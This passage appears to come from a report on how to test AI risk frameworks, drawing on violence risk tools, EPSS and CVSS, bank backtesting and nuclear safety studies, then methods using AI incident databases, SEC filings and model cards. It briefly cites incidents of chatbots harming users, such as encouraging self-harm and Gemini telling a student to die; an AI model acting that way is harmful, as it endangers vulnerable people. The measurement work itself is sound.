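There is little evidence that the tools improve care. Coid and colleagues knew of only one randomised trial of such a tool, and it found no reduction in violence. They also point out that no structured judgement tool specifies what staff should do about a high score. Completing the forms can also become a goal in itself. *A Clinical Feasibility Study of the Forensic Psychiatry and Violence Oxford (FoVOx)* cites a survey in which 90% of the UK's medium secure units used these tools, and notes that managers treat completed forms as a measure of performance.

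The defence also can't justify every use. A mistaken "high risk" rating wastes some time and money if staff use it to plan support, but it takes away a person's freedom if staff use it to keep them in hospital. Ogonah and colleagues would allow the tools to complement clinical decisions, but not to influence length of stay unless tests show high sensitivity. Nine of their 50 studies reported such figures, and sensitivity for violence ranged from 33% to 80%. An AI company could reasonably use an untested framework to organise a safety review, but it would need much better evidence before citing a low rating as a reason to skip one.

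### A realistic standard, and the conditions that made it possible

After decades of work, the best-studied tools rank roughly seven in ten pairs correctly (an AUC of about 0.70) when independent researchers test them. Wolf, Fanshawe and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of violent crime on discharge from secure psychiatric hospitals*, suggest that current approaches may have reached a ceiling. Ogonah and colleagues warn against comparing AUCs between fields, so 0.70 is not a pass mark for AI. Still, if the publisher of a new AI framework announces an AUC of 0.95, readers have good reason to look for flaws in the test before trusting the framework.

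A fairer demand is that a framework predict better than its baselines, which in these fields are an expert's unaided opinion and a short list of facts about the person's past. The tools generally predict better than unaided experts, but the full HCR-20 did not predict better than its own ten historical items. For AI, an experienced reviewer's unaided opinion would be a natural baseline. In *Selecting a risk assessment tool to use in practice*, Fazel and Wolf (2018) list ten questions for anyone choosing a tool, based on how its developers built it and how others have tested it. They note that using such tools is typically compulsory, which makes the questions more urgent.

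Researchers in psychiatry and criminal justice could learn this because their cases are numerous, fairly similar and easy to follow. Wolf and colleagues built FoVOx from the records of every patient who left a secure hospital in Sweden between 1992 and 2013. Coid and colleagues needed only six months to observe 54 violent patients. Courts and police also record outcomes for their own purposes, regardless of how a person was rated. Of the 50 studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed, 47 used new offences as their outcome. Official records miss unreported violence, but researchers who use them don't have to investigate every case themselves.

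*Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed tools for judging whether someone might commit an extremist attack. Such attacks are rare, and the reviewers found only 20 studies, averaging 58 people each. None had scored people before the outcome was known. One tool's scores had a strong average correlation of 0.62 with what people had done, but results varied widely, and assessors had worked backwards from known cases, often using news reports. Assessors agreed well in research settings, with kappas of 0.76 to 0.93, but in one of two tests in ordinary practice some kappas fell to 0.47. The reviewers couldn't recommend one tool over another, though they considered the tools useful as checklists.

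AI frameworks face both situations. Catastrophic misuse of a model resembles extremist violence because there are few past cases and assessors already know how those ended. Hiring software is closer to parole because there are many similar products and mistakes show up within months. But when a parolee commits another crime, researchers may be able to look up a conviction, while there is usually no such record when software wrongly rejects a qualified applicant.

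## What testing has shown in security, finance and engineering

Security companies run sensors that log attempted attacks every day, regardless of what anyone predicted about the targeted software. These logs give researchers a record of outcomes that nobody keeps for hiring tools, and researchers have used it to compare two ways of deciding which software flaws to fix first.

The order in which companies fix flaws matters because they can't fix them all. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research which found that companies fix only about 15.5% of their open flaws in a month. Many choose which to fix by CVSS, a severity score from 0 to 10. Wunder and colleagues found that assessors often contradict their own earlier CVSS ratings. The alternative is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone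 will try to attack a flaw within the next 30 days. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit association, manages both.

### How EPSS works

Jacobs and colleagues describe the third version of EPSS, which uses 1,477 facts about each of 192,035 published flaws. These facts include the flaw's age, the software's maker, the answers used to calculate its CVSS score, recent mentions on Twitter and whether anyone has published code for an attack. The model predicts whether the sensors will record an attempted attack, successful or not. It is a series of decision trees, each reducing the errors left by the trees before it.

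For the main test, the developers trained the model on data up to 31 October 2022. They made forecasts from information available on 1 December and compared them with attacks over the next 30 days. They report *effort*, the share of all flaws that a company would have to fix under a given rule, and *coverage*, another name for sensitivity.

| Test | Rule for choosing flaws | Effort | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
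| Version 3 | CVSS 7 or higher | 58.1% | 82.1% |
| Version 3 | EPSS 0.088 or higher | 7.3% | 82% |
| Version 3 | CVSS 9.1 or higher | about 15% | 33.5% |
| Version 3 | EPSS, same effort | about 15% | 90.4% |
| Version 4 | CVSS 7 or higher | 50.7% | 74.6% |
| Version 4 | EPSS, similar coverage | 6% | about 75% |

The version 4 figures come from *Introducing EPSS v4*, an announcement by Empirical Security, the company that now supports the model. Fixing 58.1% of flaws at random would cover about 58.1% of those under attack, so CVSS does better than random selection. But in the version 3 test, reaching the same coverage took eight times as much work with CVSS as with EPSS.

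Jacobs and colleagues also tried six simple rules. One was to fix only the flaws for which Metasploit, a toolkit for testing defences, has a ready-made attack. Attackers targeted 60.5% of those flaws within the month, but the rule covered only 14.9% of the flaws they targeted. None of the six rules was to fix the flaws attackers had targeted the month before, which might have been a harder baseline to beat.

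EPSS's developers call its Brier score of 0.0162 "objectively very low", but they don't compare it with a base-rate forecast. Attackers targeted almost 8,000 flaws that month, about 4% of the total, so a forecast of 4% for every flaw would have scored about 0.04. EPSS improved on that by roughly 60%.

### Each version against the last

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) describes the first EPSS model, which used 16 variables and could run in a spreadsheet. Using EPSS to choose which flaws to fix gave the same coverage with 181 fixes as fixing all 813 flaws with a CVSS score of 9 or more.

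On the December 2022 data, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.05 for CVSS and 0.30, 0.43 and 0.78 for the first three versions of EPSS. Empirical Security reports that version 3 became slightly less accurate over the next two years. Version 4 replaced it in March 2025, and version 5, the latest, followed on 15 June 2026. In *EPSS V5 Is Here*, the company reports that version 5 scored 0.633 on data from 4 May 2026, compared with 0.514 for version 4 and about 0.025 for random guessing.

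Version 3's score of 0.78 and version 5's score of 0.633 don't show which version is better, because the measure depends on the base rate and the developers had also widened their definition of exploitation to include malware and attacks detected on individual computers. Scores are comparable only when they come from the same data, so the developers ran old and new versions side by side.

### What independent tests found

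The developers' figures need the same caution as those from designers of violence risk tools. Two independent tests used a different outcome, inclusion in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a US government agency's list of flaws that attackers have used.

Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, looked up the monthly EPSS scores of all 1,226 flaws then in the catalogue, up to the date each was listed. Only 19.9% had ever scored 0.5 or more by that date, and 22.4% had no score at all. They conclude that EPSS may not be a reliable predictor.

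The missing scores are a real weakness, because a company can't act on a forecast it doesn't have. The 19.9% is weaker evidence, because a well-calibrated forecast can be far below 0.5 for a flaw that attackers later use. The cut-off that gave 82% coverage in the developers' test was only 0.088. This part of the study also covered only flaws that attackers had used, so it can't measure false alarms.

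The same problem affects their comparison of scores for 600 Microsoft flaws, 13 of which were in the catalogue. CVSS gave 12 of the 13 a score of 7 or more, while EPSS gave nine of them less than 0.1. But CVSS also gave 7 or more to over half of the 600, so its high scores for the 13 don't show that it did better than EPSS.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, ran a fairer comparison. They reconstructed the scores each flaw had 30 days after it was published and removed flaws already in the catalogue. They then took the top 5% of flaws under each system and counted how many entered the catalogue in the next 180 days.

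| Flaws published | Number chosen | Later listed in KEV | EPSS caught | CVSS caught | CVSS range with other tie-breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 3 to 9 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 1 to 5 |

A random 5% would have included about two of the 40 flaws in 2025. The last column accounts for ties, because CVSS gives so many flaws the same score. In 2025, 3,743 flaws tied at 9.8 for 1,678 places, which the researchers filled in order of publication. EPSS would have won that year with any other method of breaking the tie.

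The result for early 2026 could be due to chance, since 11 flaws are too few to show that EPSS had lost its advantage. In 2025, EPSS caught 14 flaws that CVSS missed, and CVSS caught three that EPSS missed. If the systems were equally good and the cases independent, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time.

Still, EPSS missed 24 of the 40 flaws, far more than the 82% coverage its developers reported might suggest. The developers counted any attempted attack on any published flaw, old or new, and about 4% of flaws were attacked in a month. Martinuz and Ceravolo looked for new flaws that would later enter an official catalogue, and only 0.1% of new flaws did.

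One flaw from December 2025 shows how the two systems can diverge. A week after publication, it had a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS score of 0.035, which put it in the top 5% on both. By day 30, its CVSS score had fallen to 8.8 because a different organisation's assessment took precedence, and it dropped out of the CVSS top 5%. Its EPSS score had risen to 0.638. The flaw entered the catalogue in March 2026.

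### The defence that CVSS measures severity

FIRST's answer to this record is that CVSS was never a forecast of attacks. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) says that base scores, the ones most people see, "should not be used alone to assess risk". Users are supposed to add information about current threats and their own systems. FIRST's guide to version 3.1 already had a section headed "CVSS Measures Severity, not Risk".

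The way FIRST built version 4 supports this defence. Experts compared the severity of 270 groups of flaws, and the designers turned the comparisons into a ranking with a method used to rank chess players. The gap between two groups in that ranking predicts how often an expert would call one of them worse, but it isn't a prediction of what attackers will do.

EPSS has the opposite gap, because it ignores how much damage an attack would cause. A hospital should fix a flaw in its drug pumps before one in the server that displays its canteen menu, even if the server is more likely to be attacked. The defence is therefore sound for anyone who uses CVSS to judge damage. But Jacobs and colleagues point out that only the base scores are available on a large scale, and a company that fixes flaws in order of base score is using severity to predict attacks, regardless of the guidance in the manual.

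### Counting the days when a bank loses more than its model allows

Banks test some of their risk models every working day. These models estimate *value at risk*, the amount that a bank's trading losses should exceed only rarely. If a bank's 99% one-day value at risk is $10 million, the bank should lose more than that on about one trading day in 100. If the model is correct, there should be about 2.5 such days, called exceptions, in 250 trading days, which is roughly a year.

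The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, published a rule for counting exceptions, the days when a bank's trading loss exceeds its risk model's estimate, in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). A model with up to four exceptions in 250 days is in the green zone, one with five to nine is in the yellow zone (now called amber), and one with ten or more is in the red zone. The committee calculated how often accurate and inaccurate models would reach each threshold.

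| Share of days the model really covers | Expected exceptions | Chance of five or more | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 2.5 | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 56.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 87.2% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 99.5% | 80.5% |

Ten exceptions in a year are almost conclusive evidence that a model is wrong, because a correct model would have that many in only about one year in 3,000. But a bad model can easily have fewer than ten. A model that covers only 97% of days has, on average, three times as many exceptions as it should, yet it stays out of the red zone 78% of the time. The committee knew that no single limit would catch most bad models without also failing many good ones, so it added the middle zone, where the bank has to show that its model is sound.

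A bad result costs the bank money because it has to hold more capital. Under the version of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* in force since January 2023, a multiplier used in setting the required capital rises from 1.5 in the green zone to 2 in the red, and the supervisor may forbid the model altogether. An individual trading desk with more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level has to switch to the regulators' standard formula.

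Two details are worth copying. If a bank can't produce its forecast or its result for a day, that day counts as an exception, so a bank gains nothing by failing to collect data. Banks must also calculate what they would have gained or lost if they had kept the previous evening's investments unchanged, because a lucky trade during the day could otherwise hide a bad forecast.

### What the test missed in 2008

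The method had been in use for about a decade when the financial crisis began. The consultancy McKinsey reports that in 2007–08 many banks had more than 30 days on which losses exceeded value at risk, when three to five would have been normal for the period. The test detected the failure, but only as the losses happened.

Good results before the crisis gave little warning of the models' failures during it. *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) found that the models of several large US banks overstated risk before and after the crisis. Exceptions during the crisis were too frequent and came in clusters. Clusters matter because the probabilities in the table assume that each day is independent. The Basel Committee had warned in 1996 that one sudden change in the markets could cause many exceptions.

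The rule also penalizes a bank only for figures that are too low. A correct model has about an 8% chance of a year without exceptions, and about a 1 in 1,900 chance of three such years in a row. That run would be strong evidence that the bank's figure was too high, but the bank would stay in the green zone. Counting exceptions also treats a loss just over the limit the same as one ten times as large, although the committee told supervisors to consider the size.

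*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014), an earlier version of the study, compared the banks' models with alternatives built from the banks' own trading revenues. One simple alternative, a GARCH model, raises its estimate of risk after turbulent days. In the crisis it had fewer exceptions than the banks' models, and those it had did not cluster. The Basel test compares a model with a fixed standard, so it can't show a supervisor that a better model was available.

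### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Engineers who assess chemical plants can't count daily failures, because a plant may run for decades without a major accident. They can still test whether separate analyses of the same plant agree. In a European project called ASSURANCE, seven teams independently analysed the risk of the same ammonia storage facility. *Assessment of uncertainties in risk analysis of chemical establishments* (Lauridsen et al., 2002) reports the results.

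The teams' estimates of how often the same accident would happen differed by orders of magnitude, and their estimates of its consequences also differed widely. If one team's estimate of the rate is 100 times another's, at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so a spread like this shows inaccuracy even when there have been no accidents to check the estimates against.

The teams that estimated probabilities largely agreed on which accidents were most important, but agreed less on the numerical estimates. Teams that looked only at possible consequences could rank the accidents completely differently. A plant manager could therefore use the probabilistic studies to decide which pipe to reinforce first, but would have little reason to trust a claim that the plant's risk was just below a legal limit.

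In their 2017 review, *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers note that several industries use such analyses widely, but that there is much less academic research on whether the results are valid. A method can evidently become routine in engineering, and even part of licensing, without much evidence that it is valid.

### Nuclear accidents and how to count them

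Nuclear power has had just enough accidents for a rough comparison with predictions. Jackson and colleagues describe the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale attempt to calculate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Its analysts combined the probabilities of smaller failures, such as a broken pump, and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

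By the time of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for a total of roughly 14,500 years. The predicted rate implied about 0.7 core melts over that time. The actual number depends on what one counts.

| What counts | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Reactors: the same accidents, with three reactors at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 2,900 |
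| Reactors, adding partial melts at Fermi 1 in the US and Saint-Laurent in France (two) | 8 | 1 in 1,800 |

Whether we count accidents or melted reactors changes the conclusion as well as the rate. If the prediction were correct, there would be about a 4% chance of three or more accidents, which is suspicious but not impossible. There would be about a 0.1% chance of five or more independent meltdowns. But the meltdowns at Fukushima weren't independent, because one tsunami cut off the power to all three reactors. Counting accidents is therefore better for testing the predicted probability, although people living nearby would care about the number of reactors.

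The denominator, the years of reactor operation, is also open to argument. Stopping the count just after a disaster makes the rate look high, and including later years would lower it to about 1 in 7,000 for accidents. The 1975 study examined two American reactors, so its defenders can object that Chernobyl, which had a Soviet design, is irrelevant to its estimate. But if they exclude Chernobyl, they must also exclude the years that reactors of that design ran safely.

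The record suggests that the 1975 estimate was too low for the world's reactors as a whole, perhaps by a factor of three or more. Accidents are too rare to establish the exact rate, and engineers partly make up for this by studying near-misses. As with the ammonia store, the analysis was more useful for finding weak points than for estimating the accident rate. The study had drawn attention to small leaks and operator errors, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island four years later.

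### What AI developers could copy

EPSS is the clearest case of a tool that improved because people tested it. Its developers had thousands of outcomes a month to test it against, from sensors that run regardless of the forecasts. They also publish each day's scores and keep the old ones, so two researchers in Milan could check them without asking permission. The evidence for banks is more mixed. Testing exposed bad models in the crisis, but large US banks still overstated their risk afterwards.

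Some AI products could meet these conditions. Suppose a company forecasts that its customer service chatbot will give seriously wrong advice in at most 1% of conversations. Outside reviewers could check a random 250 and apply the Basel limits, counting any missing conversation as an error. Bank supervisors have to wait a year for 250 results, but the reviewers could check more conversations to make the test more reliable. With 2,500 conversations and a limit of 45 errors, a chatbot with a 1% error rate would almost never fail, and one with a 3% rate almost always would.

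The company would have to repeat the test after every major update, because an update can change the error rate as suddenly as a crisis changes markets. Someone would also have to penalize failure. A supervisor can raise a bank's capital requirement under a rule both sides knew beforehand, but a chatbot company that fails a voluntary test can keep the result to itself.

The risk of catastrophic harm from the most advanced models is closer to the nuclear case, but harder to assess. Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers can specify and bound the ways a reactor might fail, whereas nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose model might fail, because it works in open-ended settings. Reactors of one design also run for decades, while developers replace AI models so quickly that a record covering 14,500 years of operation, or even five, would mostly describe models nobody uses any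 more.

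## How to test a framework against past AI incidents

Companies rarely publish how often their AI systems cause harm, so researchers who want to check ratings against outcomes usually have to start from news reports. Three public databases collect reports of AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined them and counted 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. In a *retrospective test*, researchers apply a framework to the systems behind such incidents, using only what people knew before the harm. They then check whether those systems get worse ratings than systems that caused no known harm.

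### Rating systems as they stood before the harm

The main difficulty is keeping knowledge of the incident out of the rating.

1. Freeze the framework. Pick one dated version and use only incidents that began after that date. Designers often add a category because of a scandal, and they shouldn't get credit for predicting the scandal that inspired it.
2. Choose the incidents by rule. Take every later incident that fits a written definition, or a random sample of them, instead of the famous ones.
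3. Collect documents that existed before the harm, such as technical documentation and test results. Databases often list an incident under the date when someone reported it. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the median gap between the start of the harm and the recorded date was 117 days. A document from that gap may already reflect the harm.
4. Add comparison systems. These should be similar products, in use at the same time, with no recorded incident.
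5. Hide which systems had incidents. Remove the names and mix the files together. Assessors will still recognise some cases, so they should report which ones, and the researchers should repeat the analysis without them. If a language model does the rating, its training data should end before the incidents began, or it may simply remember them.

Suppose researchers find 50 systems with incidents and 200 comparison systems, and assessors rate 60% of the first group and 30% of the second as high-risk.

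| | Rated high | Rated low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No recorded incident | 60 | 140 | 200 |

odds ratio = (30 ÷ 20) ÷ (60 ÷ 140) = 3.5

The odds of a high rating were 3.5 times as high for systems that later had an incident as for those that didn't. Because there were so few incidents, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 1.8 to 6.6.

Of the 90 high-rated systems, 30 had an incident, but that 33% depends on the researchers' decision to collect four comparison systems for every incident, so it can't be used as a high-rated system's chance of having one. With 2,000 comparison systems and the same share of them rated high, the figure would be 30 of 630, or 5%, and the odds ratio would still be 3.5.

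To get an absolute probability, the researchers need to know how many systems were in use and how many of them had incidents. If the 50 incidents were all that occurred among 10,000 systems, about 1% of high-rated systems and 0.3% of low-rated ones had an incident. If there were a million systems, both figures would be a hundred times smaller. A retrospective test of this kind can therefore support the claim that high-rated systems have incidents about 3.5 times as often, but it can't check a forecast that 1% of them will have one.

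### What the incident databases leave out

AI incident databases count different things. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near-harms, and that the AIAAIC repository includes events that could have caused harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's monitor defines an incident as requiring actual harm. People review the entries in the first two, while software compiles the monitor's entries from news reports.

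All three depend heavily on journalists. California offers a rare chance to compare such a database with a fuller record, because companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads must report every collision within ten days. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared those reports with monthly counts of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation was only 0.12. They also used each record to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The phases matched in 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance. Some of the mismatch may arise because the database also includes incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas that a person was supervising.

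Press attention can make a useless framework look good. Suppose a framework rates 30% of all systems high-risk, regardless of how harmful they are. If journalists were 3.5 times as likely to report an incident when the system had a high rating, 60% of the recorded incidents would involve high-rated systems, and the researchers would get the table above. This is a realistic worry, because a facial recognition system for police is likely both to get a high rating and to interest a newspaper. Choosing comparison systems with similar press coverage would reduce this bias.

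Unreported incidents can also hide a real link. If 20 of the 200 comparison systems had caused harm that nobody reported, and assessors had rated 60% of those 20 high-risk, the correct odds ratio would be 4.1 instead of 3.5.

Attention also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that public interest in AI increases the number of reports, while individual failures may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites research that found news attention per fatal aviation accident rose between 1996 and 2017, even as accidents became rarer.

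Some harms hardly appear in incident databases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that the three databases rely mostly on English-language sources and favour sudden, legally visible events. A child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces such an event. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, add that people who secretly use AI at work or university have strong reasons to keep it out of the news. A framework that correctly warned of these harms would get no credit in a retrospective test.

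Comparing AI incident databases tends to underestimate how many incidents are missing, because the databases often draw on the same news stories. If two independent sources each recorded 100 incidents and had 20 in common, a standard calculation would put the total at about 500 (100 × 100 ÷ 20). Shared news stories make the overlap larger than it would be by chance, which lowers the estimate.

**Duplicates** inflate incident counts. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found eight matches in the OECD monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general stories about how chatbots behave left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses software to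 merge news reports of the same event, and keeps only reports that identify who was involved, the AI system, the type of event, and a time or place. Counts can also understate harm, since one entry may describe harm to thousands of people.

**Unclear attribution** removes incidents from the test, because nobody can rate an unidentified system. Allmendinger and colleagues classed 3,828 incidents as malicious use, and the records for 1,706 of these named no organisation as the system's provider or deployer. Hoffmann (2025) notes in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that outsiders usually can't tell which underlying model was involved. The remaining incidents are likely to over-represent large, well-known companies.

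Incident data don't include the number of AI systems in use, so a rising total may mean only that more people use AI. Mengesha and colleagues illustrate this with rough estimates for the United States. They estimate that chatbots responded badly to users seeking support about suicide or self-harm in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But the total number of such conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a bad response fell from 60% to 33%. The estimates apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, and the researchers give only a 59% probability that harm per conversation really fell while use grew.

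To compare the risks of two kinds of AI system, an evaluator has to count the systems as well as the incidents. Hoffmann writes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with how capable a model is, because many incidents involve simple, single-purpose systems. But these systems could account for many incidents just because there are more of them.

### Last year's incidents as a baseline

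A framework's publisher might predict that AI-enabled fraud will increase and then point to a rise in recorded fraud. If recorded incidents of every kind rose by half, the rise in fraud doesn't show any insight, because extending the recent trend in incident counts would have predicted it too.

Forecasting each category's share of incidents is a harder test. If 22% of last year's recorded incidents involved malicious use, the baseline forecast for this year is also 22%. If the publisher forecast 30% and the result is 27%, the publisher was wrong by three percentage points and the baseline by five, so the framework did better that year. Both forecasts are about the incidents databases will record, which may differ from those that happen.

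For individual systems, the company's record of past incidents is a strong baseline. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to company filings. Someone who guessed that the next such incident would involve one of the five would usually have been right without assessing any system. Part of that success would come from the companies' size and the attention they get, but a framework still has to predict better than this baseline. Researchers should build the baseline only from incidents before the freeze date, since choosing the five companies afterwards would overstate its accuracy.

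### When a list covers every incident

Publishers of risk lists often test them by sorting past incidents into their categories. Hoffmann reviewed more than 200 incidents and identified six ways AI leads to harm, three intentional and three unintentional. Hoffmann then sorted 200 randomly chosen incidents into these six categories to check that they still applied to newer cases, and describes the result as comprehensive.

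Covering all 200 incidents is weak evidence that a list could have been used to predict them, because a broad enough list covers anything. A list with the categories "intentional" and "unintentional" would also cover all 200, and it would have been just as complete in 1950. Hoffmann's sixth category is unintended harm from using AI in a given context, which could include almost any accident that doesn't fit elsewhere. Hoffmann's list may still be very useful for choosing safeguards, since a security patch won't fix a harmful use of a working system.

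Sidhu and colleagues call it an open problem whether a list can cover every incident without becoming too coarse to be informative. Narrower lists sometimes miss harms. When Li and colleagues applied harm categories from earlier work to 499 incidents involving generative AI, no category covered AI-generated material swamping a system meant for people. For example, several magazines stopped taking online submissions after a flood of poor AI-written stories. The missing category is evidence against the earlier lists. The revised list, with 41 harms, fits the incidents well partly because Li and colleagues used the same incidents to revise it, so a fair test of it would need new incidents.

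Even a test on later data can fail to measure whether a framework predicts harm. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that takes a new AI product and recommends past incidents its makers should learn from. In a test on products from a later 20-month period, a language model rated the tool's recommendations above those of a generic alternative in 85% of comparisons. But nobody checked whether the products later caused the kinds of harm the tool had suggested. The project's data, which covers 10,443 products and 2,034 incidents, would be a good starting point for that check.

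### What companies disclosed before 1,901 incidents

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must tell investors about important risks. Their filings aren't risk frameworks, but the warnings are dated, so researchers can compare them with later incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues did this with 18,229 filings from 328 companies.

They used language models to sort the incidents and warnings into the 24 risk types of the MIT AI Risk Repository. A human coder who checked samples agreed closely with the main model, with a kappa of 0.92 for incidents and 0.89 for filings. They were left with 1,901 of the 9,001 incidents, because most involved no company that files with the SEC and others had no suitable filing before or after them.

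| When the company disclosed this type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk before the incident in 852 cases, or 44.8%. The share was 62% for system failures, such as errors and security flaws, and 1% for social harms, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. The study's headline figures, 67% and 2%, also include risks that companies first disclosed after the incident.

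In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned in its filings of the first type of harm but not the second.

Companies' differing disclosure habits don't explain the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues randomly swapped the risk types among each company's incidents within each year. After the swap, 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms would have counted as disclosed beforehand. The real figure is modestly higher for system failures, at 62%, and far lower for social harms, at 1%. The most likely reason is that the filings exist to protect investors, and harm to the public rarely costs a company much. The filings gave almost no warning of social harms, but that isn't evidence that anyone tried to predict those harms and failed.

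The matching of warnings to incidents is also loose. In a sample of 94 incidents that counted as disclosed both before and after, the main language model classified 46 as cases where the company had described the same harm for the same kind of system. It classified another 43 as matches to a general remark, such as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed," and the other five as mismatches.

Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the comparison with broader categories.

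| What counted as a match | Disclosed beforehand | Never disclosed | Social harms never disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same one of 24 risk types | 44.8% | 50.0% | 98% |
| Same one of 7 broad domains | 52.8% | 42.3% | 58% |
| Any AI harm at all | 71.1% | 25.5% | 33% |

Matching the same filings more broadly raises the companies' apparent foresight from 45% to 71%. With seven domains, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would count as a warning about damage to the news media. Social harms go undisclosed more often than system failures at every level of matching, so this finding doesn't depend on the choice of categories.

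The study has no false-alarm rate, which is a more serious obstacle to using it as a test of prediction. It starts from incidents and looks back for warnings, but doesn't count the warnings that no incident followed. A company that warned of all 24 risk types every year would have a perfect score. Other results in the study suggest that many companies were adding general warnings. The share of companies disclosing any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. Only 6% of new disclosures came within a year of a similar incident at the same company. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, which could reflect better foresight or just longer lists of risks.

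This happened earlier with cybersecurity disclosures. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which companies' warnings were associated with later breaches. The link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to disclose the risk whether or not they were especially exposed to it.

Researchers could estimate the false-alarm rate from much of the same data. For each company and year, they would divide the 24 risk types into disclosed and undisclosed, then count how many of each were followed by an incident the next year. The disclosures would help predict incidents if incidents followed 10% of the disclosed types and 2% of the undisclosed ones, but not if they followed 5% of both.

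### Model cards and the harms in the news

Developers who share AI models often publish a *model card*, which describes the model's uses and limits. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected about 460,000 cards from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others. The researchers compared the risks that developers mentioned with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

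| Type of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

The largest gap is in malicious use, such as deepfake scams. Rao and colleagues call this a blind spot, and they found a smaller one among researchers, with malicious use making up 17% of the risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository. Social, economic and environmental harm makes up 18% of the researchers' risks but only 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues consider this emphasis forward-looking, since such harms take longer to appear and get less press. They may be right, but an incident database can't confirm it.

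The comparison measures coverage, because it compares totals for warnings and incidents without linking each model to its own later incidents. Suppose half of all developers warned only of bias and the other half only of fraud, and every model then caused the harm its developer hadn't mentioned. The totals would match perfectly even though every warning was wrong.

The two collections also describe different systems. The incidents include a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and a Google image search that showed a Barbie doll as the first female chief executive. Developers don't typically share systems like these on Hugging Face, where 62% of the models are language models. The comparison also doesn't test a forecast, because the cards run to July 2024 and many of the incidents happened earlier.

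To test whether model cards predict incidents, a researcher would take cards with known dates, identify the products built on each model, and check whether models whose cards warned of fraud were more often involved in later fraud. This would be difficult because few incident reports name the underlying model. Still, a developer whose card doesn't mention misuse can see from the table in the existing comparison that misuse is common enough in the news to deserve a paragraph.

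### Ten incidents and a set of escalation rules

Some frameworks are used after an incident to decide how seriously to respond. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. They applied the criteria to ten documented incidents and to altered versions of each, with details such as the number of countries affected changed. For the documented incidents, the criteria led them to escalate five, issue an alert about two and discard three.

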